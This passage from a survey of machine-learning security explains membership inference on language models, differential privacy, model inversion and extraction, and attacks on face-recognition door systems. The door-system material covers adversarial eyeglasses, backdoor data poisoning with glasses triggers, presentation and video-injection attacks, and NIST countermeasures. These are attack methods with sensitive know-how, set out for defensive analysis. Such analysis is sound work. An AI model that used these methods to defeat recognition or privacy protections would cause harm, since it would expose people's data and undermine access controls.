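Recent tests have also found LiRA less effective than it first appeared. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper applied it to language models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The attack worked, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC is the probability that the attack gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing scores 0.5. Because the AUC is an average, a few records may still be badly exposed even when it is low. *Revisiting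 the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated the attack's effectiveness. When developers use standard methods to reduce overfitting, or start from a model already trained on other data, most of LiRA's advantage disappears without making the model less accurate.

The same paper finds that LiRA's precision, the share of its "member" labels that are correct, drops substantially from near-perfect when the models generalize well and members are rare among the candidates. For example, suppose an attack correctly identifies 10% of members and wrongly labels 0.1% of non-members as members. Among 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it makes 100 correct identifications and one false one, so its precision is 99%. If the 1,000 members are instead part of a group of 100,000 people, it makes about 99 false identifications for the same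 100 correct ones, and its precision falls to about 50%. Academic tests with equal numbers of members and non-members therefore overstate how precise an attack would be in a large population where members are rare.

### The limit that differential privacy sets

A developer can also limit membership inference in advance, against every possible attack. Differential privacy is a property of a randomized algorithm $M$ that takes a dataset and releases something computed from it, such as an average or a trained model. Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in one row. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all neighbours $D_1$ and $D_2$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

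$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S] + \delta.$$

Changing one person's record can make any result only slightly more likely. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the increase, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for leaks beyond that limit. Huang and colleagues give the original version, in which $\delta$ is 0.

Algorithms achieve differential privacy by adding noise. Suppose a company publishes the average of 100 values that each lie between 0 and 1. Replacing one value can move the average by at most 0.01, so noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $0.01/\varepsilon$ is enough to hide the replacement. With 1,000 values, a tenth as much noise is enough. DP-SGD, the most widely used method for training models with differential privacy, limits how much each example can contribute to a training step and then adds noise to the step.

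The bound on membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let $D_1$ contain Alice's record, and let $D_2$ be the same dataset with somebody else's record in its place. The attacker examines the trained model and announces either "member" or "non-member". Let $S$ be the set of models for which he announces "member". His true positive rate is the probability that he says "member" when Alice's record was used, $\text{TPR} = \Pr[M(D_1) \in S]$. His false positive rate is the probability that he says it when her record was not used, $\text{FPR} = \Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$. Substituting these into the definition gives

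$$\text{TPR} \leq e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \text{FPR} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0$ and a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate is at most $2.718 \times 0.01$, or about 2.7%, compared with 1% for guessing. When $\delta$ is 0, the attacker's odds that Alice is a member can also rise by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. If 1% of the candidates are members, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to at most about 2.7 to 99, so the attacker should still think that Alice probably isn't a member.

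The derivation holds however the attacker chose $S$, even if he has unlimited computing power and knows every other record in the dataset. In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) contrasts such worst-case guarantees with defences that rely on hiding a model's workings, which motivated attackers have got around.

The strength of the guarantee depends on its parameters, however. Vassilev and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau used $\varepsilon = 19.61$ for its 2020 release. Since $e^{19.61}$ is about 330 million, the bound allows an attack with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of one in 330 million. Such an attack may not exist, because the analysis covers the worst case. Developers choose large values because small ones reduce accuracy too much. To estimate how much an algorithm leaks in practice, auditors plant unusual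 artificial records in the training data and try to detect them. If they recognize 20% of these records at a false positive rate of 1%, and $\delta$ is 0, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ must be at least 20 and the true $\varepsilon$ at least about 3, apart from sampling error.

### Model inversion

Membership inference requires the attacker to have the record already. In model inversion, the attacker starts with a label or part of a record and tries to recover the rest. Fredrikson and others made the first such attack, on a model that recommended doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of the patient's details, but not one genetic marker. He ran the model with each possible value of the marker and chose the value that best fitted the known dose, allowing for the model's usual error and for how common each value was.

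This method needs a short list of possible values, and there is no such list for a face. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced the list with a gradient search. Their attacker knows a person's name and has access to a face recognizer that returns a confidence for each name. He looks for an image $x$ that minimizes

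$$c(x) = 1 - f_{\text{name}}(x),$$

where $f_{\text{name}}(x)$ is the model's confidence that $x$ shows the named person. He starts with an all-black image, calculates how the cost changes with each pixel, moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to 5,000 times.

Fredrikson and colleagues tried this on three neural networks trained to recognize 40 people from seven photographs each. They showed paid online workers each recovered face next to photographs of five real people, and asked them to pick out the person or say that the person was absent. For the simplest network, the workers were right about 75% of the time, and up to 87% of the time when the person was among the five. Guessing among the six answers would succeed about 17% of the time. The two more complex networks made fewer recognition errors but gave blurrier faces. The test was easy,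 with only 40 people to recover and five photographs to choose from, but it showed that someone with only a name and access to a model could obtain a recognizable picture.

Those results required access to the model's gradients. An attacker who can only send queries must estimate the gradients by changing one pixel at a time. Each photograph has about 10,300 pixels, so one step of the attack takes roughly 20,600 queries, or 24 minutes at 70 milliseconds a query. Fredrikson and colleagues estimated that the query-only attack would take 50 to 80 days per face for the two complex networks. For the simplest network, it took about a minute. Rounding the reported confidences to the nearest 0.05 made the recovered face unrecognizable, but the researchers did not test whether an attacker could adapt.

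Later attackers adapted partly by searching fewer images. *The Secret Revealer* (Jia and others, 2020) reports that earlier attempts to invert neural networks had not produced convincing results. Its attack uses a generative model that learns from public photographs to produce realistic faces, so the attacker searches among plausible faces instead of all possible arrangements of pixels. According to *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025), query-only attacks with such generators can now give better results than comparable attacks with access to gradients.

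*Robust Privacy* (2026) describes a model inversion attack by Kahla and colleagues that works even when the model returns only a label, without confidence scores. The attacker makes small changes to an image and uses the ones that change the label to estimate which direction to move in. Rounding confidence scores therefore makes inversion harder, but even withholding them may not prevent it. *Robust Privacy* attributes the leak to outputs that are sensitive to small changes in the input, and proposes giving the same answer to every input within a certain distance of the query.

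Generators make the results harder to judge because everything they produce looks like a face. A realistic picture may reflect the public photographs more than the model under attack. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) counts two generator-based attacks as successful when a classifier assigns the recovered image to the correct identity. This is weaker evidence than human recognition, since a classifier may identify the person correctly from an image in which nobody would recognize them.

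It is also unclear how much an inversion reveals about the training data. Vassilev and colleagues hold that it recovers a representative of a class, not an actual training image. For a stop-sign recognizer, the result would be a typical stop sign, which is public knowledge. For a face recognizer in which each class is one person, it would be a likeness of that person. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) uses the term "inversion" more broadly, to include recovering individual training examples.

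Most office doors rely on stored templates, unlike Fredrikson and colleagues' recognizer, and the employees' photographs may never have been in the training data. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* had to add a classification layer with 1,000 identities to its face-recognition model before it could try the two attacks. At a door that uses templates, the greater risk to employees is probably that an attacker will try to rebuild their faces from those templates, as *LBFTI* (2026) sets out to do.

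Inversion can also reveal private information about people whether or not their records were in the training data. If smokers tend to need a certain dose, a model that reflects this helps an attacker guess that a patient smokes. Fredrikson and colleagues found that inversion can also leak more about people in the training data than about others. They tested decision trees trained on lifestyle surveys, using the published counts of how many respondents had followed each path through a tree. Their attack inferred sensitive answers, such as marital infidelity, with no false positives for people who had taken part, but with much lower precision for people who hadn't. Differential privacy addresses this second kind of leak. It does not guarantee that what a model learns about people in general stays hidden, and attempts to use it against property inference have had negative results.

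### Model extraction

An attacker can extract some models using only simple algebra. The linear stop-sign model of the previous section computes its score as a weighted sum of 1,000 features plus a constant $b$. The attacker can recover the score from the probability $p$ that the model returns, because the score equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. He first submits an input in which every feature is 0. If the model returns 0.5, the score is 0 and so is $b$. He then sets only the first feature to 1. If the model returns 0.525, the score is about 0.1 and so is the weight of that feature. He repeats this for each remaining feature, and after 1,001 queries he has every parameter and a copy that gives the same answers as the original.

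Neural networks are harder to copy. If somebody swaps two neurons in the same layer together with their connections, the list of weights changes but every output stays the same, so an attacker cannot tell from queries which arrangement the owner has. Vassilev and colleagues cite a finding by Jagielski and others that exact extraction is impossible in general, and that even finding a model that always behaves identically is computationally intractable in the worst case. Attackers usually train an approximate copy on the answers to selected queries. Others measure the hardware instead. In one experiment, researchers recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic signals of the chip that ran them.

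Differential privacy does not protect against model extraction, because it hides individual training records but not the function the model computes. Owners can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that well-resourced attackers can get around both measures. Some attackers want the copied model for its commercial value, while others use it to prepare an evasion attack.

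### Why a forced error is not a privacy violation

These attacks make it possible to state precisely why forced misclassification belongs under integrity and not under privacy:

1. An attack belongs under the property whose loss makes it succeed.
2. A forced error can succeed while the attacker learns no secret.
3. A privacy attack can succeed while every output is correct.
4. Therefore, forcing an error is not in itself a privacy violation, and violating privacy does not in itself involve forcing an error.

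The stop sign supports the second premise. If a vandal puts a sticker on it and a car later drives through the junction without stopping, his attack has succeeded, although he has learned nothing about the car, its model or its training data, and may never hear what happened. Membership inference supports the third premise, because it works best on records that the model classifies correctly and with confidence. Inversion would be a weaker example, because before the attack reaches a recognizable face, the model gives an employee's name to many images that show nobody, and one could call those answers errors.

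A forced error reveals something about the model, but that alone does not make it a confidentiality attack. When the latch opens for a stranger in a mask, he learns that the mask works. If his goal was to enter the building, this information is a by-product, because he would be inside even if he had opened the door by luck and learned nothing. The attack would belong under confidentiality if he had come only to find out which masks work and walked away from the open door.

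The same method can be used to attack either integrity or confidentiality. Fredrikson and colleagues' search follows the gradient towards a high score for a chosen name, as an evasion attack does. The attacker violates integrity if he holds the resulting image up to the camera and the door unlocks, and confidentiality if he looks at the image and recognizes the employee. The first premise is the easiest to dispute because an analyst could classify attacks by method instead, but that would group these two outcomes together, although they harm different people and call for different defences.

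If an analyst classified attacks by their final purpose, the same attack could fall into different categories. Fooling the door would be a confidentiality attack for a spy who wants to read confidential files, an integrity attack for someone who wants to alter the accounts, and neither for a thief who wants the laptops. The purpose affects how much harm the intruder can do, but the door's owner doesn't know which of them will come and needs the door to keep out all three.

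*On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) observes that security in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, which covers control over both the use and the modification of information, is essential to guaranteeing privacy. An attack on integrity may therefore put privacy at risk, but the observation does not support the related objection that every such attack is also an attack on privacy. Breaking the lock on a filing cabinet, for example, makes it possible to read the files but does not itself disclose them.

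### Opposite flows of information

Two formal models from the 1970s also support the distinction between confidentiality and integrity. The Bell–LaPadula model, developed for military computers, protects confidentiality. It gives every user and file a level of secrecy and restricts what users at each level may read and write. Biba's model applies the same idea to integrity, with levels that represent how trustworthy the information is.

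| Model | Reading | Writing | What the rules prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell–LaPadula | nothing above one's own level | nothing below one's own level | secrets flowing down |
| Biba | nothing below one's own level | nothing above one's own level | unreliable information flowing up |

In Bell–LaPadula, an officer with secret clearance may read public documents but may not copy secrets into them. In Biba, a program that controls brakes may not take instructions from a source less trustworthy than itself.

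Anyone can alter what a camera sees, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign, so the image has low integrity, yet it determines a decision that needs high integrity. Biba forbids this flow of information, but Bell–LaPadula permits it because a public image contains no secret. Membership inference, by contrast, reveals information about secret training records to a member of the public through the model's answers. Bell–LaPadula forbids this flow, while Biba permits it because reliable information does not harm a less reliable recipient.

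The two models show that stopping secret information from leaking out does nothing to stop untrusted information from getting in, and vice versa. But both models control who may read or write a file, and neither describes what someone can infer from a long series of permitted answers. Biba's strict rules would also forbid a car from braking in response to a camera image, so a practical system needs a way to check untrusted input before acting on it.

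### Defeating a surveillance camera

The hardest case for this argument is an attacker who wants privacy. A woman might walk past a camera whose operator compares every face with a database of residents and records where each person goes. She wears glasses whose patterned frames make the software fail to identify her. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment in which similar printed frames made a face-recognition model misclassify the wearer, and they discuss it among attacks on the integrity of predictions.

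A person who evades biometric recognition to protect her own privacy is attacking the system's integrity. She succeeds when the system wrongly outputs "no match" even though she is in the database, and she extracts nothing from the database or the model. In Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, she has regained some ability to decide who receives information about her. An operator who classified her attack as a privacy attack might respond by encrypting the database, which would not help him recognize her.

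"Attack" here means only that she acts against the wishes of whoever controls the system. Those wishes may be unlawful or unjust, so the term doesn't imply that she is in the wrong.

Suppose she instead queries the operator's model to find out whether it was trained on her photograph. This is membership inference, and every answer she receives may be correct. It is an attack on confidentiality because the operator wants to keep the contents of the training data secret. By the usual definition, it is also a privacy attack because the secret concerns a person, even though that person is the attacker and nobody else learns anything about her.

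## Biometric access control

When an employee walks up to the office door, the system uses an image of her face to determine whether to release the latch. Each of the several steps in this process can go wrong by accident, and an attacker can interfere with most of them.

### From the camera to the latch

The camera takes one or more images. Software finds the face, rotates and scales it to a standard position, and may request another image if the first is too dark or blurred. A separate check tests for signs that the camera is facing a mask or photograph instead of a live person. A neural network then converts the image into a list of numbers, often several hundred. Training has made these lists similar for images of the same person and different for images of different people. The template stored when the employee enrolled is a list of the same kind.

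The system then measures how close the new list $u$ is to the template $v$. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Suppose each list has only two numbers and Alice's template is (0.6, 0.8). A new image of her gives (0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.96. A stranger's image gives (0.96, −0.28), which scores 0.35. With a threshold of 0.7, the system accepts Alice and rejects the stranger. If Alice has permission to use this door at this hour, the controller releases the latch.

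A company can enrol a new employee without retraining the network, because enrolment only adds one more list.

Two images of the same face almost never give the same list. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) explain that sensor noise and variation in how people present themselves make a threshold necessary. With any threshold, the system will sometimes fail to match a person with her own template and will sometimes match an impostor. The frequencies of these errors are called the false non-match rate and the false match rate, respectively. According to NIST, operators usually choose a threshold that keeps false matches rare, because a person who is wrongly refused can try again or identify herself another way.

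The NIST guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are the first major revision since 2017 (NIST, 2025). They were written for logging in to online services, not for doors, but their figures are still a useful benchmark because a door camera relies on the same kind of comparison.

### One comparison or a thousand

Some doors require a card showing who the person claims to be. The system then compares the person's face with the one template stored for that identity, which is called verification. Other doors have only a camera, so the system compares the face with every template on file. This is called identification, and it gives a stranger many more chances to match someone.

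If a single comparison has a false match rate of $f$ and comparisons are independent, a stranger has a probability of $(1-f)^N$ of matching none of $N$ templates. The probability that he matches at least one is therefore

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

A biometric system with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 wrongly accepts about one stranger in 10,000 when strangers have to claim an identity. If they don't, the system compares each stranger with everyone enrolled. With 1,000 enrolled employees, the probability of at least one false match is then $1 - 0.9999^{1000}$, or about 9.5%.

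| Enrolled people | False match rate 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (verification) | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.0% |

The comparisons are not really independent, because they all use the same image of the same stranger. Someone with a very ordinary face may resemble several employees while most strangers resemble none, which would make the chance of at least one match lower than 9.5%. However the comparisons depend on each other, that chance is at most 10%, the sum of the separate probabilities.

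The risk also grows with the number of strangers who try to get in. If 20 strangers try the camera-only door, the chance that it opens for at least one of them is about 87%. If each has to present a card and match one template, the chance is about 0.2%.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* set separate limits for one-to-one comparisons and database searches when people enrol in an online service. One-to-one comparisons must have a false match rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate of at most 1 in 100. A database search, which a service may use to check whether an applicant has already enrolled under another name, may wrongly identify somebody in at most 1 in 1,000 searches. With 1,000 people on file, that requires a false match rate of about 1 in a million per comparison. The test database must be at least 90% as large as the real one, since a search that works well with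 100 people can fail with 10,000. A person must also check any match before the service rejects an applicant because of it, since different people can match, and NIST gives twins as an example.

In 2023, Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* reported that the draft NIST guidance tightened the false-match limit for one comparison from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, partly because the technology had improved. At the old limit, a camera-only door serving 1,000 employees could have admitted most strangers.

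### Chance impostors

NIST requires systems to meet the limit against "zero-effort" impostors, who are not trying to look like anyone else. A tester compares images of many people with one another's templates and counts the matches. The result is an average over chance pairings of faces.

Even among chance impostors, the false match rate varies widely. The US Department of Homeland Security has been testing commercial systems that compare a selfie with the photograph on an identity document, in its Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR). Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports on the first part of the test, with 16 vendors and 1,632 volunteers. In the median system, the false match rate was about 11 times higher for demographically similar pairs of people than for random pairs. If the same ratio held for a system with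 a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 for random pairs, a stranger who resembled all 1,000 employees in age, sex and background would have roughly a two-in-three chance of matching one of them. No workforce is that uniform, but an attacker can choose an impostor who resembles many of the employees.

NIST limits such differences. Its login rules apply the limit of 1 in 10,000 to every demographic group. Its enrolment rules allow each group's error rates to be up to 25% worse than the overall rate, so if the overall false match rate is 0.0001, no group's may exceed 0.000125. Both sets of rules require one fixed threshold for everybody.

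One reason NIST gives for restricting the use of biometrics is that the false match rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks", in which the attacker prepares his input. A low false match rate shows that few ordinary faces score above the threshold with Alice's template. It does not measure how hard it is to make something that does, and a photograph of Alice scores very well. A four-digit PIN also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a random guess, but that figure does not apply to a thief who has watched the owner type it.

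A different measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate, covers prepared attacks. It is the share of attempts with a given kind of fake, such as a printed photograph, that the whole system accepts as the person the attacker is imitating. NIST's target is below 7%, which is 700 times the limit for chance impostors. Both figures can apply to the same camera.

### Entry, lockout and dodging

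A stranger whom the system accepts as Alice has violated integrity, whether he wore a mask or bribed somebody to alter a template.

An attack that makes the system refuse everybody violates availability. An attacker could do this without any knowledge of machine learning by painting over the lens. He could also exploit the limits on failed attempts. Under NIST's rules, a biometric system may allow at most five failed attempts in a row, or ten if it can detect presentation attacks, before it imposes a delay of at least 30 seconds on each further attempt. After 50 failures, or 100 with detection, it must disable the biometric check and offer another method if one is available. These limits prevent a stranger from making unlimited attempts, but someone who can make attempts in Alice's name can use them up and lock her out. NIST acknowledges this risk for login attempts in general and suggests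 lengthening the delay as failures accumulate, among other measures.

If a door has only a camera, the system has no card to link a failed attempt to an account, so it has to count failures for the door as a whole. One persistent stranger could then lock out the entire staff.

Ordinary errors make small attacks of this kind hard to notice. NIST recommends a false non-match rate of less than 5% for logging in. If 500 employees arrive in the morning and the rate is 5%, the system wrongly rejects about 25 of them on their first attempt even without an attack. An attack that raised that number to 30 would probably go unnoticed, but one that raised it to 300 would be noticed because of the queue at the door.

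Dodging means preventing the system from recognizing one's own face. This is usually pointless at the office door, which stays locked to anyone the system doesn't recognize. But it helps an attacker get past a watchlist. For example, a casino that compares visitors with a list of cheats admits anyone who doesn't match, so a cheat who dodges gets in. Dodging is an attack on integrity in both cases. Someone who wears patterned glasses past a street camera to protect her privacy is also dodging a watchlist.

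| | Match | No match |
|---|---|---|
| Office door | latch opens | latch stays shut |
| Casino watchlist | guard stops the visitor | visitor walks in |
| Check for duplicate enrolment | a person reviews the application | second identity goes through |

The operator of a watchlist has reason to set a lower match threshold than the owner of a door would, and to tolerate the resulting false alarms. If a company used its door's high threshold for a camera meant to spot dismissed employees, those employees could evade recognition more easily.

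Biometrics specialists call dodging "evasion", which can cause confusion because in adversarial machine learning the word covers any attack that changes a trained model's input. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, use it in the biometric sense and contrast it with impersonation. They also point out that every impersonation is a form of evasion, because somebody who looks like Alice to the system no longer looks like himself. For example, a dismissed employee who returns in a mask of Alice's face both impersonates her and avoids being recognized.

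### Two early experiments

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, showed that printed eyeglass frames could produce both results. They assumed a white-box attacker and calculated a coloured pattern for the front of the frames, which covered about 6.5% of the pixels in the face image. To impersonate a person with the label $l$, they looked for the pattern $r$ that solved

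$$\min_r \sum_{x \in X} \text{loss}(x+r,\, l) + \kappa_1 \text{TV}(r) + \kappa_2 \text{NPS}(r).$$

The first term is the one minimized in ordinary evasion, but summed over a set $X$ of photographs of the wearer, so that one pattern still works when he turns his head slightly. The second term, total variation, is large when neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Keeping it small gives smooth patches of colour that a camera can pick up. The third, a non-printability score, is large when the pattern uses colours that the printer can't reproduce. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ weight the second and third terms. For dodging, the researchers lowered the score of the wearer's own name and accepted any other name as the result.

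Three of the researchers then wore the printed frames in front of a camera indoors. A model that recognized ten people labeled one man as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of his images, and a woman as one of her male colleagues in 88% of hers. The third wearer passed as the actor Clive Owen in only 16%. Against a model that recognized 143 people, two of the three impersonations worked in every image and the other in 16%. Dodging worked in at least 80% of images for every wearer and both models, which fits the earlier point that causing any wrong label is easier than causing a chosen one.

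A stranger trying to get through a door would have a harder task than the three wearers, who were all among the people the models had learned to recognize. Each model had to choose from a short list of names, whereas an access control system compares a face with stored templates and can reject it if none match. The attackers also had complete knowledge of the models. The experiment established that such an attack still works when printed and captured by a real camera under real lighting, which researchers could not take for granted in 2016.

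Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked the training data. Their attacker knew neither the model nor the rest of the training set, and could only add a few images with labels of his choice. In one version, the trigger was a single person's face, and five poisoned images among about 600,000 were enough to make the model recognize that person as somebody else. In another, the trigger was a pair of glasses. After training with about 50 poisoned images, or one in 12,000, the model gave the attacker's chosen label to more than 90% of test images with the glasses added. Photographs of people wearing real glasses also set off the backdoor, though less reliably for some wearers than for others.

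The frames that Sharif and colleagues printed worked for one wearer and one model, while a backdoored model assigns the same false identity to anyone who wears the trigger. The trigger can also be an ordinary object that a guard would not find suspicious.

Here too, the models had a fixed class for each person. At a door that uses templates, the attacker would have to poison the network that turns faces into lists of numbers, which most companies buy from a supplier. A more limited attack could exploit template updates, which NIST allows so that systems keep recognizing people whose appearance changes. If a system accepted an impostor and added his face to Alice's template, it would be more likely to accept him again. This resembles the gradual attack on an anomaly detector that Papernot and colleagues describe, and it needs no access to the network's training data. NIST requires a limit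 on how long a system may keep updating a template this way.

### Fraud against ID.me

People who attack face recognition for money have used simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues record more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool ID.me, which checks identities for US government agencies. Applicants were trying to claim unemployment benefits in other people's names. They wore masks, used deepfakes (video that software has generated or altered to show another person), or held up pictures or videos of somebody else. None of these methods requires gradients or knowledge of the model.

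The figure includes only attempts that the company noticed, so it excludes any that succeeded unnoticed. It cannot be converted to a rate without the total number of applications. The applicants also used their own phones at home, where they could prepare a fake and try again unobserved. This is harder to do in a corridor with colleagues walking past.

In another ID.me case, federal prosecutors accused a New Jersey man in 2022 of seeking about $2.5 million in benefits with forged driving licences. The licences carried other people's names and photographs of himself, sometimes in a wig, and he wore the wigs again for his selfies. The face comparison correctly matched him to the photographs, so the mistake was accepting the forged licences. An office has the same weakness if anyone can enrol a face under a false name. A more accurate camera would not fix this, because the impostor's face would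 still match the enrolled one.

The RIVR tests suggest that this is still the weaker point. In January 2026, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reported that 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum requirements for matching selfies to documents, and that 5 met the stricter goals. In March, Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* described the results for checking whether documents were genuine as soberingly poor. Results for detecting fake faces were better than those for document checks but far worse than those for matching.

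### Detecting a fake in front of the camera

A presentation attack is an attempt to interfere with a biometric system by presenting something to its sensor. Detection can be passive, where software examines an ordinary image or video for signs of a fake, or active, where the system asks the person to do something, such as blink or turn their head. Some cameras also have a depth sensor, which can tell a flat photograph from a head, or near-infrared light, which can help distinguish skin from other materials. Someone securing a door can choose such a camera, but an online service often has to work with the customer's own phone.

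Detectors make two kinds of error. The attack presentation classification error rate is the share of fakes that the detector classifies as live faces. The bona fide presentation classification error rate is the share of live faces that it classifies as fakes. As with matching, changing the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other.

Ngan and colleagues measured both for 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers, using stored pictures of about 20,000 attacks and 21,000 live people. They named the kinds of attack that several developers could detect well and kept the others secret to avoid encouraging developers to prepare for particular fakes. The table gives the best result for each kind of impersonation attack in still images.

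| Attack | Fakes missed when the detector rejects 1% of live faces | Live faces rejected when it misses 1% of fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0.0% | 0.01% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges out of view | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0.0% | 0.03% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 20.0% |

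The best algorithm differed from row to row, so no single product achieved all of these results. Most algorithms did much worse than the best. Error rates for every algorithm rose when the picture no longer showed the edges of the photograph or the attacker's hands, which suggests that some had relied more on the surroundings than on the face. The perfect score for silicone masks comes from 207 images. Even if the images were independent, a detector that misses 1.4% of masks would have about a 5% chance of catching all 207.

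Many algorithms made fewer errors with video than with a single image. Adding up the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms also gave better results than the best single algorithm for every kind of impersonation, probably because the four made different mistakes. Dodging, in which people try to avoid recognition, was harder to detect than impersonation. The best algorithm for undisclosed type 4 missed 62% of the fakes when detecting dodging, compared with 13% when detecting impersonation.

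These figures are from 2023 and cover only passive software on stored images. RIVR, which the Department of Homeland Security runs with the Transportation Security Administration and NIST, provides newer official results from tests with physical fakes. Biometric Update reports that only one of 12 passive systems missed few enough attacks to meet the minimum requirement, and only two others came close. The system that met it, from Paravision, missed 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of live people, and took 2.3 seconds.

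Three of the six active systems met the minimum requirement for detecting attacks. One of them missed no attacks but wrongly rejected about 6% of live people, a percentage point more than the test permitted. Another, from Idemia Public Security, met every minimum requirement. It missed 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of live people, and took 23 seconds on average.

A 23-second check may be acceptable to someone opening a bank account, but at an office door, 500 people would need more than three hours to get in. Even a fast detector that wrongly rejects 1% of live faces would flag about five of the 500 every morning, or about 1,250 in a year of 250 working days. In most offices, none of them would be an intruder. Guards who see that many false alarms may stop checking.

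An overall error rate can also hide a weakness against one kind of fake. In Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track*, the company Aware says its active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and its passive system blocked every attack in class C. An attacker would choose the kind of fake that a detector handles worst, so a buyer needs the results for each kind.

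NIST requires presentation attack detection for face recognition, recommends it for fingerprints and irises, and forbids voice recognition. Its 7% target for the success rate of fakes still allows an attacker to get in by trying repeatedly. If a fake has a 7% chance of success at each attempt and attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is $1-0.93^{10}$, or about 52%. Real attempts with the same mask tend to fail or succeed together, which lowers this probability. But a system still needs both detection and a limit on attempts, and its owner might set that limit well below the ten that NIST permits.

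### Video that never passed through the lens

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera by inserting an image or video into the connection between the camera and the software that examines its output. On a phone, the attacker may use a virtual camera, a program that supplies prepared video to an app as though it came from the real camera. MITRE, a US research organization that catalogues attacks on machine learning systems, describes a case in China that began in 2018. Two people bought high-definition photographs of faces, turned them into moving video and fed it to a tax authority's verification system through modified phones. They used the identities to issue false invoices and collected $77 million.

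An injected video lacks much of what detectors look for, such as a paper edge, glare from a screen or silicone. NIST states that comparing the face with a template does not prevent injection attacks, and that presentation attack detection makes them harder but is not sufficient. It also states that all kinds of remote enrolment are vulnerable in some way. Ngan and colleagues did not test injection, so a good result in their study does not show that a detector can catch it.

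The requirements for remote enrolment therefore concern the source of the video as well as its content:

- The service must look for signs that no genuine sensor produced the video, such as a virtual camera or a phone whose owner has removed its built-in restrictions.
- It must analyse the images for traces of manipulation, and test its software on both forged and genuine material to find out how often it errs.
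- It must send the data only over a channel that encrypts it and verifies who is at the other end.
- If a member of staff is watching by video, he must ask for unpredictable actions, such as moving an object between the camera and the face, because software that replaces a face in real time may fail when something covers it.

NIST recommends that login systems authenticate the sensor, for example through a digital signature that identifies the device. It requires systems to authenticate the sensor or the device containing it when a central server makes the comparison. In July 2026, Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported that the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services, had published criteria for NIST's new guidelines, including some for detecting injected video.

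An office door is easier to protect from this attack than a phone, because the owner controls the camera and the cable. If the camera signs each image with a secret key, an attacker who splices into the cable can't produce a valid signature. Signing doesn't stop someone from holding a photograph in front of the lens, since the camera would sign that image too.

Injecting a video replaces data on its way to the software, which is unauthorized modification in the sense of FIPS 199. Wearing a mask alters no data, but it can open the door to a stranger just as an injected video can. Cryptography can protect the data on the cable, but detecting a mask requires judging the image itself.

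### A face is not a secret

NIST does not accept a biometric check on its own, however accurate. Besides the risk of active impersonation, it notes that biometric traits are not secret. An attacker can photograph Alice in the street, so he rarely needs to reconstruct her picture from a model. He can also lift her fingerprints from things she has touched, or capture her iris pattern with a high-resolution camera. An employee can change a stolen password but not her face. Some template-protection methods let a company revoke a template and issue a replacement, but NIST describes their availability as limited.

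The guidelines therefore permit biometrics only together with a physical authenticator, something the person carries. For the office, that means a card as well as a camera. With the card, the system makes a single comparison instead of searching 1,000 templates, so an unprepared stranger needs a stolen card and then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being accepted. An attacker with a good fake still has better odds, but he has to steal the card of the employee he is imitating, and she may report the loss before he uses it.

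NIST also requires an alternative that uses no biometrics, which helps people the camera fails to recognize or who refuse to enrol. At a door, this might be the card and a PIN. An attacker who has stolen the card and seen the PIN can then get in without facing the camera, so the door is only as secure as whichever method is easier to defeat.

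## Autonomous vehicles and stop signs

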